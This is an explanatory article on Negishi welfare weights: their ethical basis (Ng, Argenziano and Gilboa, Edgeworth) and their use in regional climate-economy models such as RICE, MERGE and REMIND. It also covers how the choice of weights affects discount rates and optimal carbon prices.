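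Ng concludes that a society can reach any given degree of equality with less loss through general taxes and subsidies than by rejecting projects because they benefit the rich. Higher taxes discourage people from earning, but Ng argues that rejecting such projects has the same effect, since people respond to everything a government does to redistribute income. Rejecting the projects also wastes their net gains.

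Ng's argument depends on the taxes and subsidies following, at least in the long run. That may be plausible within a country but is much less so between countries. *Valuing Deaths Caused by Climate Change* finds the case for the Kaldor–Hicks approach weaker for global problems than for domestic ones because compensation is less likely. Ng's argument is also a poor defence of the Negishi sum, because a planner with fixed Negishi weights would accept the project but reject the taxes and subsidies, which take $7 million from the rich to give the poor $6 million.

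### Why the match fails for large changes

In a cost–benefit analysis, a transfer of $80 from Ana to Ben has no net cost. She would pay $80 to avoid it and he would pay $80 to get it. But the Negishi planner counts a loss of $73.61, because Ben's marginal utility falls as he gets richer, while his weight stays fixed at its market-outcome value.

The two methods can also disagree about projects that increase total income. Suppose a project raises Ben's income by $20 and lowers Ana's by $15, with prices unchanged. It passes a cost–benefit analysis because the net gain is $5. The Negishi planner values Ben's gain at $13.86 and Ana's loss at $15.66, so it rejects the project. If the project were a hundredth of the size, both methods would accept it.

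Fixed weights can protect the poorer person as well. If a project costs Ben $15 of his $20, it passes a cost–benefit analysis as long as Ana gains more than $15, but the Negishi planner would require her to gain about $30. For large changes, the Negishi sum therefore favours the existing distribution more than cost–benefit analysis does, whichever person gains.

*Incorporating Social Welfare in Program-Evaluation and Treatment Choice* (2021) criticizes measures that add up people's gains and losses in money for implicitly assuming that the social value of an extra dollar is constant. Cost–benefit methods designed for small changes also become less accurate as policies get larger.

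With large changes, even willingness to pay becomes ambiguous. Suppose Ben has an income of $20 and a well, and losing the well would hurt him as much as losing half his income. He would pay at most $10 to keep it. To give it up willingly he would want $20, because without the well he would need twice his income to be as well off as before. Ana has a use for the well that is worth between $11 and $12 to her on either measure.

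Kaldor's version of the compensation test requires that Ana could compensate Ben for the loss, and she could not, since he would want $20. Hicks's version requires that Ben could not pay Ana enough to leave the well alone. He would pay at most $10, which is too little, so the transfer passes. The Negishi planner values Ben's loss at $13.86 and so would leave him the well. If losing it hurt him only as much as losing 1 per cent of his income, the amount he would want for the well and the amount he would pay to keep it would differ by a fifth of a cent.

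### Measuring utility by what people notice

Saying that the weights favour the rich requires a common utility scale. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, propose one based on the limits of perception. A just noticeable difference is the smallest change that a person can detect reliably, usually defined as three times out of four. Ernst Weber found in the 1830s that this difference is roughly a fixed percentage of the starting level, so more weight must be added to a heavy load than to a light one before the person carrying it notices.

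Duncan Luce applied this to economics in 1956, using the example of sugar in coffee. Nobody can taste the difference between a cup with n grains of sugar and one with n + 1, so a person is indifferent between each cup and the next. If that made her indifferent between the first cup and the last, she wouldn't care how much sugar she had. Most people do care, so the standard assumption that indifference carries over in this way must be wrong.

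Luce instead assumed that person i prefers x to y only if u_i(x) − u_i(y) exceeds a threshold δ_i. This threshold provides a unit of utility, because we can count the noticeable steps between two outcomes. A starving person notices an extra ten cents' worth of bread, but someone who spends $500 a day probably wouldn't notice an extra dollar. Experiments could therefore, in principle, measure diminishing marginal utility.

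This still doesn't show that one person's step should count as much as another's. Argenziano and Gilboa derive that from an axiom they call Consistency. If two allocations differ only in what person i receives, society prefers one of them exactly when she does. Society therefore treats the two as equally good if she cannot tell them apart. It follows that raising anyone's utility by one of her own steps raises society's utility by exactly one of society's steps. Adding up the steps gives the sum of u_i/δ_i, so each person's weight is one over her threshold. (Strictly, the theorem gives this sum only for allocations that are a whole number of steps apart for everyone.)

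They illustrate the idea with two professors, Frank and Ted, who both want the only reserved parking space. Frank uses a wheelchair, so the three steps on the way from the other spaces are an obstacle for him, while Ted might climb them without noticing. These weights would give Frank the space, whereas in a market Ted might get it simply because he is richer.

The published version, *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2019), keeps the theorem but omits the analysis of markets. In it, Argenziano and Gilboa discuss an awkward case in which two people share a fine bottle of wine and an ordinary one. The connoisseur gets the fine one because she notices more differences between the wines, but she may have acquired her palate by being able to afford good wine. If the other person could learn to appreciate it too, a planner who looked further ahead might give him some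 of it now, though this requires a model with more than one period.

Ng adds that Consistency is convincing only if people care about nothing but their own consumption, which rules out public goods, envy and smoke from a neighbour. Ng had derived the same sum from a different axiom in 1975 and called it "unweighted". The two versions differ only in units, because Ng measures each person's utility in noticeable steps from the start, while Argenziano and Gilboa divide by δ_i afterwards.

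### One dollar, one vote

The 2016 paper uses this scale to describe what a market maximizes. Argenziano and Gilboa first restate Negishi's theorem and its converse, that any maximum of a weighted sum of utilities is an equilibrium for some endowments. They then ask how large the weights are when they measure utility in noticeable steps.

If Weber's law holds for each good and Consistency applies across goods as well as people, each person's utility is a sum of logarithms, like Ana's and Ben's. Person i's marginal utility of good j is then a_ij/x_ij, where a_ij describes how sensitive she is to that good. The planner's condition requires α_i × a_ij/x_ij to be the same for everybody. If everyone is equally sensitive to one of the goods, the a's for that good cancel, so each person's weight is proportional to how much of it she has.

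If the good is money saved for one's children, each person's weight is her wealth. Argenziano and Gilboa call this principle "one dollar one vote". They contrast it with Edgeworth's weights, which they liken to "one person one vote" because those weights treat people equally after accounting for their sensitivities.

The slogan "one dollar, one vote" depends on the choice of good. Argenziano and Gilboa also suggest calories or sleep, and using either as the common good would bring the weights much closer together, because a person who saves a thousand times as much as another doesn't eat or sleep a thousand times as much. The slogan also depends on logarithmic utility. At η = 2, someone with nine times the wealth gets 81 times the weight, which is well over one vote per dollar. But if the slogan means only that the planner values an extra dollar equally whoever receives it, it is true for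 any η.

Argenziano and Gilboa object that markets take unequal endowments as given, not that trade causes the inequality. Trade only improves on what people already own. In an economy with a single good, nobody trades, yet richer people still get larger weights.

### Edgeworth's own conclusions

In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), Edgeworth wrote that "Just-perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable", but he did not think this led to equality. He imagined bringing everyone up to the point where life is neither happy nor unhappy, and then handing out further means in small portions. The first portion would go to somebody with the highest capacity for pleasure, meaning somebody who gets more pleasure from any given means and from any addition to them. The next would go to another person of the same capacity, because the first would now gain less from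 it. Someone with a lower capacity would get a portion only once those with higher capacities would gain no more from it than that person would. The division would approach equality only in a famine.

Edgeworth supposed that this capacity rose with evolution and was greater in men and in people of skill and talent. He thought the principle "every man, and every woman, to count for one" should be applied very cautiously. He considered the objection that such differences came from education hardly tenable, given what was known about heredity.

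In *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, Baccini (2025) argues that this inequality was part of Edgeworth's system from the beginning. In 1877 Edgeworth wrote a person's pleasure as k × (f(y) − f(β)), where y is what she receives, β is the least that gives any pleasure, and k is her capacity for pleasure. He used a famous gorilla, Mr Pongo, to show that not every creature should count for one. Baccini regards that example as a step towards ranking humans in the same way.

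If f is the logarithm, Edgeworth's planner gives people means in proportion to k. If Ana's capacity were nine times Ben's, she would receive 90 sacks and he would receive 10, just as in the market. An observer therefore cannot tell from the allocation alone whether a planner gave Ana more because she enjoys grain more or because she owned more of it. But if Ana and Ben swapped endowments before trading, the Negishi planner would give Ben the 90 sacks, while Edgeworth's planner would still give them to Ana.

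## How regional climate models use the weights

An integrated assessment model combines a model of the economy with a model of the climate so that economists can compare climate policies. Production emits carbon dioxide, which warms the climate, and the warming reduces later output. Cutting emissions costs money now and avoids damage later. One of the earliest of these models, William Nordhaus's DICE, treats the world as a single economy, so its planner only weighs the present against the future. Its successor RICE divides the world into regions, so its planner also needs welfare weights to weigh one region against another.

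### What RICE maximizes

RICE stands for Regional Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. Nordhaus and Yang (1996), in *A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies*, divided the world into ten regions, though they sometimes merged five of these into a "rest of the world" to save computing time. Each region has its own population, capital and technology. The planner chooses how much each region consumes, invests and spends on cutting emissions in every period. In the form that Keller, Yang and colleagues (2003), in *Carbon Dioxide Sequestration*, give for a later version of RICE, the planner maximizes the sum, over all regions i and periods t, of

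ω_i(t) × L_i(t) × ln c_i(t) / (1 + ρ)^t

Here L_i(t) is the region's population, c_i(t) is its consumption per person and ω_i(t) is its welfare weight. The pure discount rate, ρ, is the rate at which the planner discounts well-being only because it comes later. Nordhaus and Yang set it at 3 per cent a year. Logarithmic utility means η = 1.

If a region receives an extra dollar and shares it equally, each person gets 1/L_i dollars and gains 1/(L_i × c_i) in utility. The total gain across the L_i people is 1/c_i, which depends on consumption per person but not on population. In the 1990 data that Nordhaus and Yang used, income per person in the United States was about 50 times that in China at market exchange rates. If consumption per person differed by the same ratio, a planner with equal weights would value an extra dollar in China about 50 times as much as one in the United States.

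### Why equal weights redistribute income

Such a planner keeps moving goods from rich regions to poor ones until consumption per person is the same everywhere. This happens even without direct transfers in the model if the regions are linked in any other way. Yang and Nordhaus ran into this problem in a 2006 study of how rich countries might transfer clean technology to poor ones. With equal weights, large amounts of capital flowed out of the richest region through the small channel meant for technology. They called these flows "redistributions under the pretext of technological transfers" (quoted in Stanton 2010, *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*). They said that only Negishi weights would give transfers of a realistic size and direction.

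Keller and colleagues used the weights for a different reason. They wanted to study when to capture carbon dioxide and store it underground or in the ocean, and wrote that without Negishi weights, climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". They accepted that, under the model's utility function, large flows of capital to poor regions would greatly improve social welfare. They called the technique descriptive rather than prescriptive.

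Alan Manne, one of the developers of another regional model, MERGE, suggested reading the weights as "dollar voting rights" over the world's resources, because each region's weight equals its share of the world's wealth in equilibrium. This is the logarithmic case of "one dollar, one vote", with regions in place of people.

These accounts are compatible, but they support different claims. Yang and Nordhaus appeal to realism, since rich countries do not send poor ones a large part of their income. Keller and colleagues argue for keeping two policy questions separate, so their argument would hold even if large transfers were feasible.

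### One weight per region

Nordhaus and Yang began with what they called the pure Negishi solution, which gives each region a single weight for the whole period the model covers. The search for the weights resembles the one for Ana and Ben. Each region may borrow and lend, but it must end the period with no foreign debts or assets, so its total spending matches its total income.

This produced capital flows between regions that Nordhaus and Yang considered unrealistically large. They noted that other ways of computing the equilibrium would have given the same flows, so Negishi's method was not the cause. When capital can move freely, a planner with one weight per region equalizes ω_i/c_i across regions in every period, so the ratio between two regions' consumption per person never changes. A poor region that is going to catch up in income therefore has to borrow heavily at first and repay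 later.

Suppose the world consists of North and South, which have equal populations, log utility and no pure discounting. Nobody can store goods from the first half of the century to the second. Income per person in North is $100,000 in both halves. In South it is $10,000 in the first half and $50,000 in the second. In a market with free borrowing, South would borrow about $13,300 per person in the first half, more than its income in that period, and repay about $18,200 in the second. Its consumption would be 21 per cent of the world total in both halves, and North's weight would be 3.7 times South's.

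Nordhaus and Yang therefore limited borrowing. Neither a region's current account deficit nor its net foreign assets could exceed 10 per cent of its output. They reported that the limits made almost no difference to their results, but this created a new difficulty because carbon prices were no longer the same everywhere.

To see why, suppose that cutting one more ton of emissions costs region i an amount p_i, its carbon price. The planner counts this cost as

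ω_i × u′(c_i) × p_i

where u′(c_i) is the marginal utility of consumption. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so the planner cuts emissions until this product is equal in all regions. Carbon prices are then equal only if ω_i × u′(c_i), the planner's value of an extra dollar, is equal too.

Free borrowing would ensure this. But if South cannot borrow at all, it consumes only $10,000 per person in the first half of the century. With weights of 3.7 to 1, the planner values an extra dollar in South at 2.7 times one in North, and sets South's carbon price at 37 per cent of North's. In the second half, South consumes $50,000 per person, and its carbon price is 86 per cent higher than North's.

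### A weight for each region and period

Nordhaus and Yang assumed that countries could trade emission permits freely, which would give permits one price worldwide. To make the planner's prices agree with this, they let the weights change over time. The procedure for finding time-varying Negishi weights has five steps:

1. Solve the model without transfers between regions.
2. Calculate the marginal utility of consumption in each region and period.
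3. Set the weight for that region and period to one over this marginal utility.
4. Solve the model again with these weights held fixed.
5. Recalculate the weights from the new consumption levels, and repeat until they stop changing.

Accounts of the procedure differ slightly. Nordhaus and Yang started from arbitrary weights and kept their limits on capital flows, while Stanton describes a first run with no trade between regions and then a single weighted run. The difference probably matters little, because the changes in consumption from climate policy are much smaller than the consumption gaps between regions, so the first set of weights is already close to the last. Nordhaus and Yang found that the search for weights converged very quickly, and they saw no sign of multiple equilibria.

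This procedure takes each region's consumption in a period roughly as given and finds the weights under which a planner would not want to redistribute it. Negishi's own loop instead compares each region's lifetime spending with its lifetime income. A model with six regions and 25 periods has 150 weights under this procedure, one for each region in each period, and six under Negishi's.

The table applies three sets of weights to North and South. The first two rows assume that goods can move freely between the regions within each period.

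| Weights | North's weight relative to South's, first half | Second half | South's consumption, first half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | $55,000 | $75,000 |
| One Negishi weight per region | 3.7 | 3.7 | $23,300 | $31,800 |
| Time-varying Negishi weights | 10 | 2 | $10,000 | $50,000 |

With time-varying weights, an extra dollar counts equally in both regions in each half of the century. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* explains that this achieves two aims, leaving the planner nothing to gain from transfers and making the carbon price the same in every region.

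A single carbon price and a ban on transfers between regions can conflict. The usual argument for a single price is that it minimizes the total cost of a given cut in emissions. If cutting a ton costs $100 in North and $37 in South, moving one ton of cuts from North to South saves $63 in total. But South bears the $37 cost, so it benefits only if North pays it more than that. Without such a payment, different carbon prices can be Pareto efficient. *On Differentiated Carbon Prices and Discount Rates* (Anthoff, Dennig and Emmerling, 2021) cites Graciela Chichilnisky and Geoffrey Heal's 1994 result that, in a single-period model without lump-sum transfers between countries, only one of the efficient allocations has equal carbon prices.

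### A market that prices carbon

The weights keep the market's distribution of income, but the planner also counts the damage that each region's emissions do to the others, which unregulated market prices leave out. Nordhaus and Yang compared three cases. In the market case, nobody limits emissions. In the noncooperative case, each country chooses the policy that is best for itself, taking other countries' policies as given. In the cooperative case, the planner maximizes the Negishi-weighted sum.

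| Run | Average carbon tax in 2000, per ton of carbon | Cut in emissions in 2000 | Warming by 2100 | Total net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | $0 | 0% | 3.06°C | $0 |
| Noncooperative | $0.24 | 2.3% | 2.97°C | $43 billion |
| Cooperative | $6.19 | 9.7% | 2.84°C | $344 billion |

The amounts are in 1990 dollars, and the benefits are discounted to 1990. A tax of $6.19 per ton of carbon is about $1.69 per ton of carbon dioxide.

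The noncooperative run needs no weights to compare regions. The computer optimizes each region's policy in turn, holding the others fixed, and repeats this until no region would change its policy. To reproduce the temptation to leave emissions cuts to others, Nordhaus and Yang also divided the benefits to each group of countries by the number of countries in it. Each of the 38 countries in the medium-sized group therefore counts only a thirty-eighth of what the group would gain from its own cuts.

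The cooperative outcome is still a kind of market equilibrium, but in a market with tradable emissions permits. Nordhaus and Yang describe it as equivalent to giving each country permits for exactly the amount it emits in that outcome. Permits then have a single price, and no country needs to buy any from another. Here, a "market outcome" means one reached after countries have agreed on an efficient limit for emissions and on who owns the permits.

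That agreement would be hard to reach. The United States gains only $0.8 billion in the cooperative run, compared with $2.9 billion in the noncooperative one, because it must make large cuts early and receives a small share of the later benefits. The rest of the world gains $225 billion. A country that cared only about its own consumption might therefore refuse to join, even though the weights favour rich countries.

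The division of permits is also only one possibility. Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026) show in *Coase Meets Negishi* that setting aside global inequality still leaves more than one efficient outcome, because climate change and climate policy themselves redistribute income. If countries have a right to pollute, those that benefit from emission cuts must pay for them, whereas if countries have a right to be free of pollution, polluters must pay for the damage. Each rule has its own efficient outcome, welfare weights and international payments. The usual Negishi weights involve no payments, and Lang and colleagues interpret them as a mixture of the two rights.

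Negishi weights follow from the regions' endowments, but ownership of the atmosphere is unsettled, so the modeller has to assume who owns it. A modeller who rules out transfers between regions makes that assumption implicitly.

Nordhaus and Yang also used the weights to measure changes in welfare. After finding the equilibrium, they changed assumptions such as the climate parameters or the cost of cutting emissions, then solved the model again with the same weights. If the weights had changed too, they could have accounted for part of any change in measured welfare. Nordhaus and Yang said they took the existing distribution of income as a starting point for judging improvements and were not defending it.

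### How changing weights alter discount rates

Weights that change over time affect how the planner compares a region's present with its own future, as well as how it compares regions. When the weights are scaled to sum to one in each period, South's weight rises from 0.09 to 0.33. Relative to South's earlier well-being, the planner then counts its later well-being 3.7 times as heavily as people in South do. North's weight falls from 0.91 to 0.67, so the planner counts North's later well-being 0.73 times as heavily as people there do.

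Anthoff and colleagues derive the general rule. Under isoelastic utility, a region's weight is proportional to c_i^η. If its consumption per person grows at rate g_i and the world average grows at rate ḡ, its scaled weight changes from one period to the next by the factor

[(1 + g_i) / (1 + ḡ)]^η

(The average is a generalized mean, which for η above 1 gives extra influence to regions with high consumption.) The planner multiplies this factor by the ordinary discount factor, 1/(1 + ρ). For small growth rates, the result is the same as giving region i a pure discount rate of about

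ρ + η × (ḡ − g_i)

Anthoff and colleagues write γ for η. The pure rate falls below ρ where growth is faster than average and rises above it where growth is slower. The next table uses Nordhaus and Yang's values, η = 1 and ρ = 3 per cent, and an average growth rate of 3 per cent. The last two columns give the discount rate on consumption, which equals the pure rate plus η times growth. This formula, the Ramsey equation, includes growth because an extra dollar is worth less to people who will be richer.

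| Growth of consumption per person | Pure rate people actually have | Pure rate the weights imply | Consumption discount rate without the weights | With the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| 3% | 3% | 3% | 6% | 6% |
| 5% | 3% | 1% | 8% | 6% |

The weights thus give every region the same discount rate on consumption, however fast the region grows. With these values, they make the pure rate negative in any region that grows more than 3 percentage points faster than average, so the planner counts the well-being of that region's future inhabitants more heavily than that of its present ones.

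In RICE's market run, the ratio of income per person in the United States to that in China falls from about 50 in 1990 to 6.6 in 2100. If consumption follows income, the ratio of the two countries' weights falls by the same proportion. The planner's pure discount rate for China is then on average about 1.8 percentage points a year lower than its rate for the United States, although Nordhaus and Yang assumed a rate of 3 per cent for people in both countries.

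Anthoff and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2021 working paper that the weights discount future consumption more in countries with high growth, and they keep the phrase in the abstract of the version published in 2026. This contradicts the working paper's derivation and main text, in which the weights lower the discount rate in those countries.

The discount rate largely determines how much action a climate model recommends now, because the costs come early and most of the benefits come decades later. Anthoff and colleagues point out that a difference of about 1.5 percentage points a year in the discount rate separated Nicholas Stern, whose 2006 review for the UK government called for urgent cuts, from Nordhaus, who favoured a slower start. Compared with using each region's own discount rate, the weights make future damage count for more relative to present costs in fast-growing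 regions and for less in slow-growing ones, so their effect on the overall recommendation depends on where the damage falls.

### Why efficient carbon prices may differ between countries

The same discount rates determine how fast a carbon price should rise. The economist Harold Hotelling argued in 1931 that the price of an exhaustible resource, such as oil, must rise at the rate of interest. Owners would do better to sell their oil now and invest the money if the price rose more slowly, and to wait if it rose faster.

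Under a limit on total emissions, the right to emit is also an exhaustible resource. If a country's carbon price rises more slowly than its discount rate, the country gains by emitting one more ton this year and one less next year. It saves this year's carbon price and pays next year's, which is worth less to it after discounting. Total emissions are unchanged and no other country loses, so a plan with this price path is not Pareto efficient. If the price rises faster than the discount rate, the country gains by doing the reverse. A plan is therefore efficient only if each country's carbon price rises at that country's discount rate.

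If capital moved freely, all countries would face the same interest rate, and a single carbon price could be efficient everywhere. When capital can't move freely, countries' discount rates differ, so their efficient carbon prices rise at different rates.

North and South illustrate the loss from ignoring this. With time-varying weights and a fixed limit on total emissions, both have a carbon price of, say, $100 in the first half of the century and $136 in the second. South will be five times richer by the second half, so it values a dollar then at only 20 cents in the first half. If South emits one more ton early and one less later, it gains $100 and then loses $136, which it values at about $27. If North does the opposite, it loses $100 and then gains $136, both of which it values in full because its income doesn't change. South is better off by about $73 and North by about $36, while world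 emissions in each half of the century stay the same.

In effect, North has lent South $100 and received $136 in return. Changing the timing of emission cuts partly substitutes for the missing capital market. The gains disappear only when South's carbon price rises fivefold between the two halves while North's stays constant.

Anthoff and colleagues estimate how far this would separate carbon prices in practice. Since 1980, consumption per person has grown about 3 percentage points a year faster in India than in the United States. With η = 1.5, this implies that India's carbon price should have risen 4.5 percentage points a year faster. They expect the growth gap to narrow but to average at least 1 point over the coming decades. A 1-point gap would make India's carbon price grow 1.5 points a year faster, which over 50 years would multiply the ratio of India's price to the American price by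 about 2.1. For the two prices to be equal in 2070, India's price in 2020 would have to be less than half the American one.

This conclusion requires only Pareto efficiency, not any concern for the poor, and it doesn't determine what share of the world's emissions each country should have. India's price starts lower because India is growing faster, and a rich country with the same growth rate would have the same rising path.

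The size of the difference is less certain than the logic. Anthoff and colleagues infer discount rates from growth rates, which assumes that the Ramsey equation describes how people in both countries save. They mention several obstacles that could keep the rates apart, such as the risk that a government will default or seize property, but do not choose between them. The direct evidence they cite on returns to capital is mixed. One study finds no systematic difference between countries once returns are measured correctly, and another finds the opposite. If an extra dollar of investment earned the same everywhere, a government could delay emissions cuts and invest the savings at that common return, which would weaken the case for different carbon prices.

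They also leave open whether countries would gain by trading permits when prices start out unequal, since the trade might loosen or tighten the limits on capital. They expect removing those limits to be worth far more than adjusting carbon prices to account for them.

Nordhaus and Yang had defended their method by interpreting the result as a competitive equilibrium in which preferences or technology limit capital flows, for example because investors prefer their home country. They conceded that the result might depart from a market equilibrium if the limits worked by rationing, so that some regions wanted to borrow more than they could. The limit does ration borrowing in the North and South example, since South would borrow at the going rate if it could. Anthoff and colleagues show that the time-varying solution is efficient only if people's pure discount rates differ in exactly the way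 the weights imply. Nobody has suggested that people's rates differ in this way, so the criticism seems right on this point.

### Which models use which weights

The objection applies to weights that vary over time. A single weight per region multiplies the region's well-being by the same number in every period, so it doesn't change the region's own choice between present and future. The main regional models have not all used the same version.

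| Model | Form of the weights | Role in the model |
|---|---|---|
| RICE | One per region and period | Standard cooperative solution |
| MERGE | One per region | Found by repeated adjustment |
| REMIND | One per region | One of two solution methods |
| WITCH | One per region and period, in some publications | Optional, for cooperative runs |

Researchers still use RICE's weights. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, in its May 2026 version, runs a 2010 version of RICE and uses the Negishi solution as the benchmark for other weights. Other groups have adopted the time-varying method for particular studies, including some with FUND, another regional climate model.

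MERGE stays closer to Negishi's original procedure, updating one weight per region until the model reaches an equilibrium. Manne was describing weights of this kind when he said that each weight equals a share of world wealth. They reflect what a region owns over the whole period rather than what it consumes in a particular decade.

REMIND, a model from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), has two solution methods. *Macro-economy*, part of the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium's model documentation, describes both for version 1.7. The Negishi method adjusts the weights until each region's payments to and from the others balance over the whole period. In PIK's code for this method, the solver maximizes a single variable for global welfare and repeats this with increasingly strict settings. The Nash method, named after the game theorist John Nash, has each region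 maximize its own welfare at given world prices and adjusts the prices until supply meets demand.

One method therefore searches over weights and the other over prices. According to IAMC's *Trade*, they give the same solution if regions affect each other only through trade. In REMIND the solutions can differ because energy technologies become cheaper as the world builds more of them. When one region builds solar panels, the Negishi planner counts the benefit to other regions, while a region maximizing its own welfare doesn't.

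The Nash method now appears to be the usual one. Ariadne, a German research project on the energy transition, describes trade in REMIND as running through "nash-markets" in which world prices adjust from round to round. PIK's *80 optimization*, which lists the settings for version 3.7.0, still mentions the Negishi method, but that doesn't show that anyone still uses it.

WITCH normally needs no weights. IAMC's *Model concept, solver and details* describes a model in which each region maximizes its own welfare while taking account of what the others do, as in the noncooperative run of RICE. Modellers can also add up the regions' welfare to find a cooperative solution, which requires choosing weights. Anthoff and colleagues list a 2009 version of WITCH among the models that used time-varying weights.

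The evidence on RICE50+, a more recent model in the RICE family, is limited. IAMC lists it among the models with an algorithm similar to REMIND's Negishi method, but cites Nordhaus and Yang's 1996 paper, which describes the original RICE. The final weights in the original RICE vary by period, unlike REMIND's.

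## What the weights do to carbon prices

In RICE, Negishi weights give the planner no reason to move income between regions. A modeller can also forbid such transfers and choose the weights on other grounds. Simon Lang's *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* does this and compares the carbon prices a planner would choose with Negishi weights and with equal weights. The equal-weight planner would like to send money to poorer regions but can't, so it can help them only through climate policy.

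### Three optimal policies

Lang's basic model has two regions, North and South, and a single period. Each region starts with an endowment of income, pays for its own emission cuts, suffers climate damage that depends on the two regions' combined cuts, and consumes what is left. Each further ton costs more to cut than the one before. Everyone has the same utility function, but people in North are richer. A region facing a carbon price cuts emissions until the next ton would cost more than the price.

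Let b_i be the damage, in dollars, that region i avoids when anybody cuts one more ton. Let r_i be the number of extra tons region i cuts when its carbon price rises by a dollar, and u′_i the marginal utility of consumption there. The conditions for the best carbon price p are then:

| Planner | Condition |
|---|---|
| Negishi weights | p = b_N + b_S |
| Equal weights, one price | p × (u′_N r_N + u′_S r_S) = (r_N + r_S) × (u′_N b_N + u′_S b_S) |
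| Equal weights, a price per region | u′_N p_N = u′_S p_S = u′_N b_N + u′_S b_S |

With Negishi weights, the carbon price equals the worldwide damage, in dollars, that cutting one more ton of emissions avoids. The planner may set different prices in the two regions but has no reason to, because an extra dollar counts equally in both.

With equal weights and one price, the left side of the condition is the utility people lose when the price rises by a dollar and both regions cut more. The right side is the utility they gain from the damage those cuts avoid. The planner raises the price until the two are equal.

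With equal weights and regional prices, cutting the last ton of emissions lowers utility by the same amount in each region, and that loss equals the utility the whole world gains from avoiding the ton's damage. North's carbon price is higher because a dollar is worth less utility there. Lang calls these cuts welfare-cost-effective because they achieve their total reduction with the smallest loss of utility, whereas the Negishi solution achieves its total at the lowest monetary cost.

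Suppose North has 3 billion people with $50,000 each and South has 5 billion with $10,000 each. With log utility, an extra dollar adds five times as much utility in South as in North. Each ton of emissions cut avoids $20 of damage in each region. Each extra dollar on the carbon price cuts emissions by 30 million tons in North and 10 million in South. The net gains in the table are avoided damage minus the cost of cuts.

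| | Negishi weights | Equal weights, one price | Equal weights, regional prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in North | $40 | $60 | $120 |
| Price in South | $40 | $60 | $24 |
| Total cut (tons) | 1.6 billion | 2.4 billion | 3.84 billion |
| North's net gain | $8 billion | −$6 billion | −$139 billion |
| South's net gain | $24 billion | $30 billion | $74 billion |

With regional prices, North loses almost twice as many dollars as South gains. The equal-weight planner still prefers this outcome, because it counts South's $74 billion gain as heavily as $370 billion in North. North's loss is about 0.1 per cent of its income, but North would be better off with no climate policy.

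When transfers are impossible, the regional prices and the Negishi price are Pareto efficient. The single equal-weight price of $60 is not, because prices of $50 in North and $33 in South would cut North's loss to about $1 billion and raise South's gain to about $31 billion. Lang doesn't think a ban on differing prices is realistic, since carbon prices already differ widely between countries. The single price is useful for comparing the two sets of weights because it gives both planners the same kind of policy to choose.

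Because carbon prices differ between the regions, both could also gain from trading emission permits. If the total stayed at 3.84 billion tons, permits would sell for $96, and North would gain about $9 billion and South about $26 billion. Lang, whose own model has no permit market, recounts that Chichilnisky and Heal proposed dividing permits according to the regional-price optimum and then letting countries trade.

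### Why equal weights can raise or lower a single price

Giving poor people more weight makes their climate damage count for more, but it does the same for what they pay to cut emissions. The single equal-weight price is therefore higher than the Negishi price only if

b_S / b_N > r_S / r_N

Raising the price above the Negishi level helps South and hurts North if South's share of the benefit from cutting one more ton is larger than its share of the extra cuts. With a single price, the last ton costs the same to cut everywhere, so a region's share of the extra cuts is also its share of the extra cost.

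In the example, South receives half the benefit and makes a quarter of the cuts, so equal weights raise the price from $40 under Negishi weights to $60. If the two regions' responses to the price were swapped, South would make three quarters of the cuts. The Negishi price would still be $40, but the equal-weight price would fall to $30.

Lang calculates how large the difference could be if South has 3.7 times as many people as North and North's income per person is 3.2 times South's, roughly as in 2023. The table gives the equal-weight price divided by the Negishi price at η = 1, with damage and cuts measured per dollar of each region's income.

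| Extra cuts in South, relative to North | Damage in South half as large | Equal damage | Damage in South twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.40 |
| Equal | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Twice as large | 0.71 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Inequality makes the difference larger but doesn't determine its direction. With twice the damage in South and equal cuts, the ratio rises from 1.16 to 1.22 if η is 1.5, and to 1.39 if the income gap is also twice as wide. With equal damage and equal cuts, the ratio stays at 1 however unequal the regions are.

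Inequality matters more when prices can differ. Total cuts are then larger than in the Negishi solution if

(u′_S / u′_N) × (b_S / b_N) > r_S / r_N

The extra term on the left is the ratio of marginal utilities, which is 5 in the example. With the responses swapped, r_S/r_N is 3, so the condition holds. Regional prices would then cut emissions by 1.92 billion tons, compared with 1.6 billion under Negishi weights, even though the best single price is lower than the Negishi price.

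Lang also extends the model to two periods, with the cuts in the first and the damage in the second, 50 years later. Population growth now matters, because more people in South will suffer the damage. At η = 1, with equal damage per dollar of income and no population growth in North, the equal-weight price is 12 per cent above the Negishi price if South's population grows by 1 per cent a year, and 22 per cent above it if South's population grows by 2 per cent.

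Faster economic growth in South usually lowers the price ratio, because future victims will be less poor. At η = 1.5 and 2 per cent population growth, the ratio falls from 1.29 to 1.16 if South's income per person grows by 4 per cent a year instead of 2.

### Averaging the prices that regions prefer

Suppose one region could set a single carbon price for all regions. A region that cares only about its own consumption wants a high price if it suffers a lot of climate damage or if other regions would make most of the cuts. In the example, North would choose about $27 and South $80. The equal-weight and Negishi planners both choose a price between these two. The equal-weight price is higher than the Negishi price exactly when South prefers a higher price than North.

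Under two further assumptions, each planner's price is an average of the regions' preferred prices. Negishi weights make this an average weighted by endowment, so the price preferred by a region with three quarters of the world's income gets three quarters of the weight. The first assumption is that cutting one more ton of emissions always avoids the same damage, however many tons the world has already cut. The second is that a region's response to the carbon price is proportional to its endowment, as it would be if an economy twice the size had twice as many cuts available at each price.

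With equal welfare weights, the average is weighted approximately by population. This requires log utility and a gap in consumption per person that is close to the gap in endowments. The second condition means that climate damage and policy hardly change inequality.

The example meets all these conditions. North has three quarters of the income, so the Negishi price is three quarters of $27 plus a quarter of $80, or about $40. North has three eighths of the people, so the equal-weight price is three eighths of $27 plus five eighths of $80, or about $60. Lang describes the Negishi price as "one dollar, one vote" and the equal-weight price as approximately "one person, one vote".

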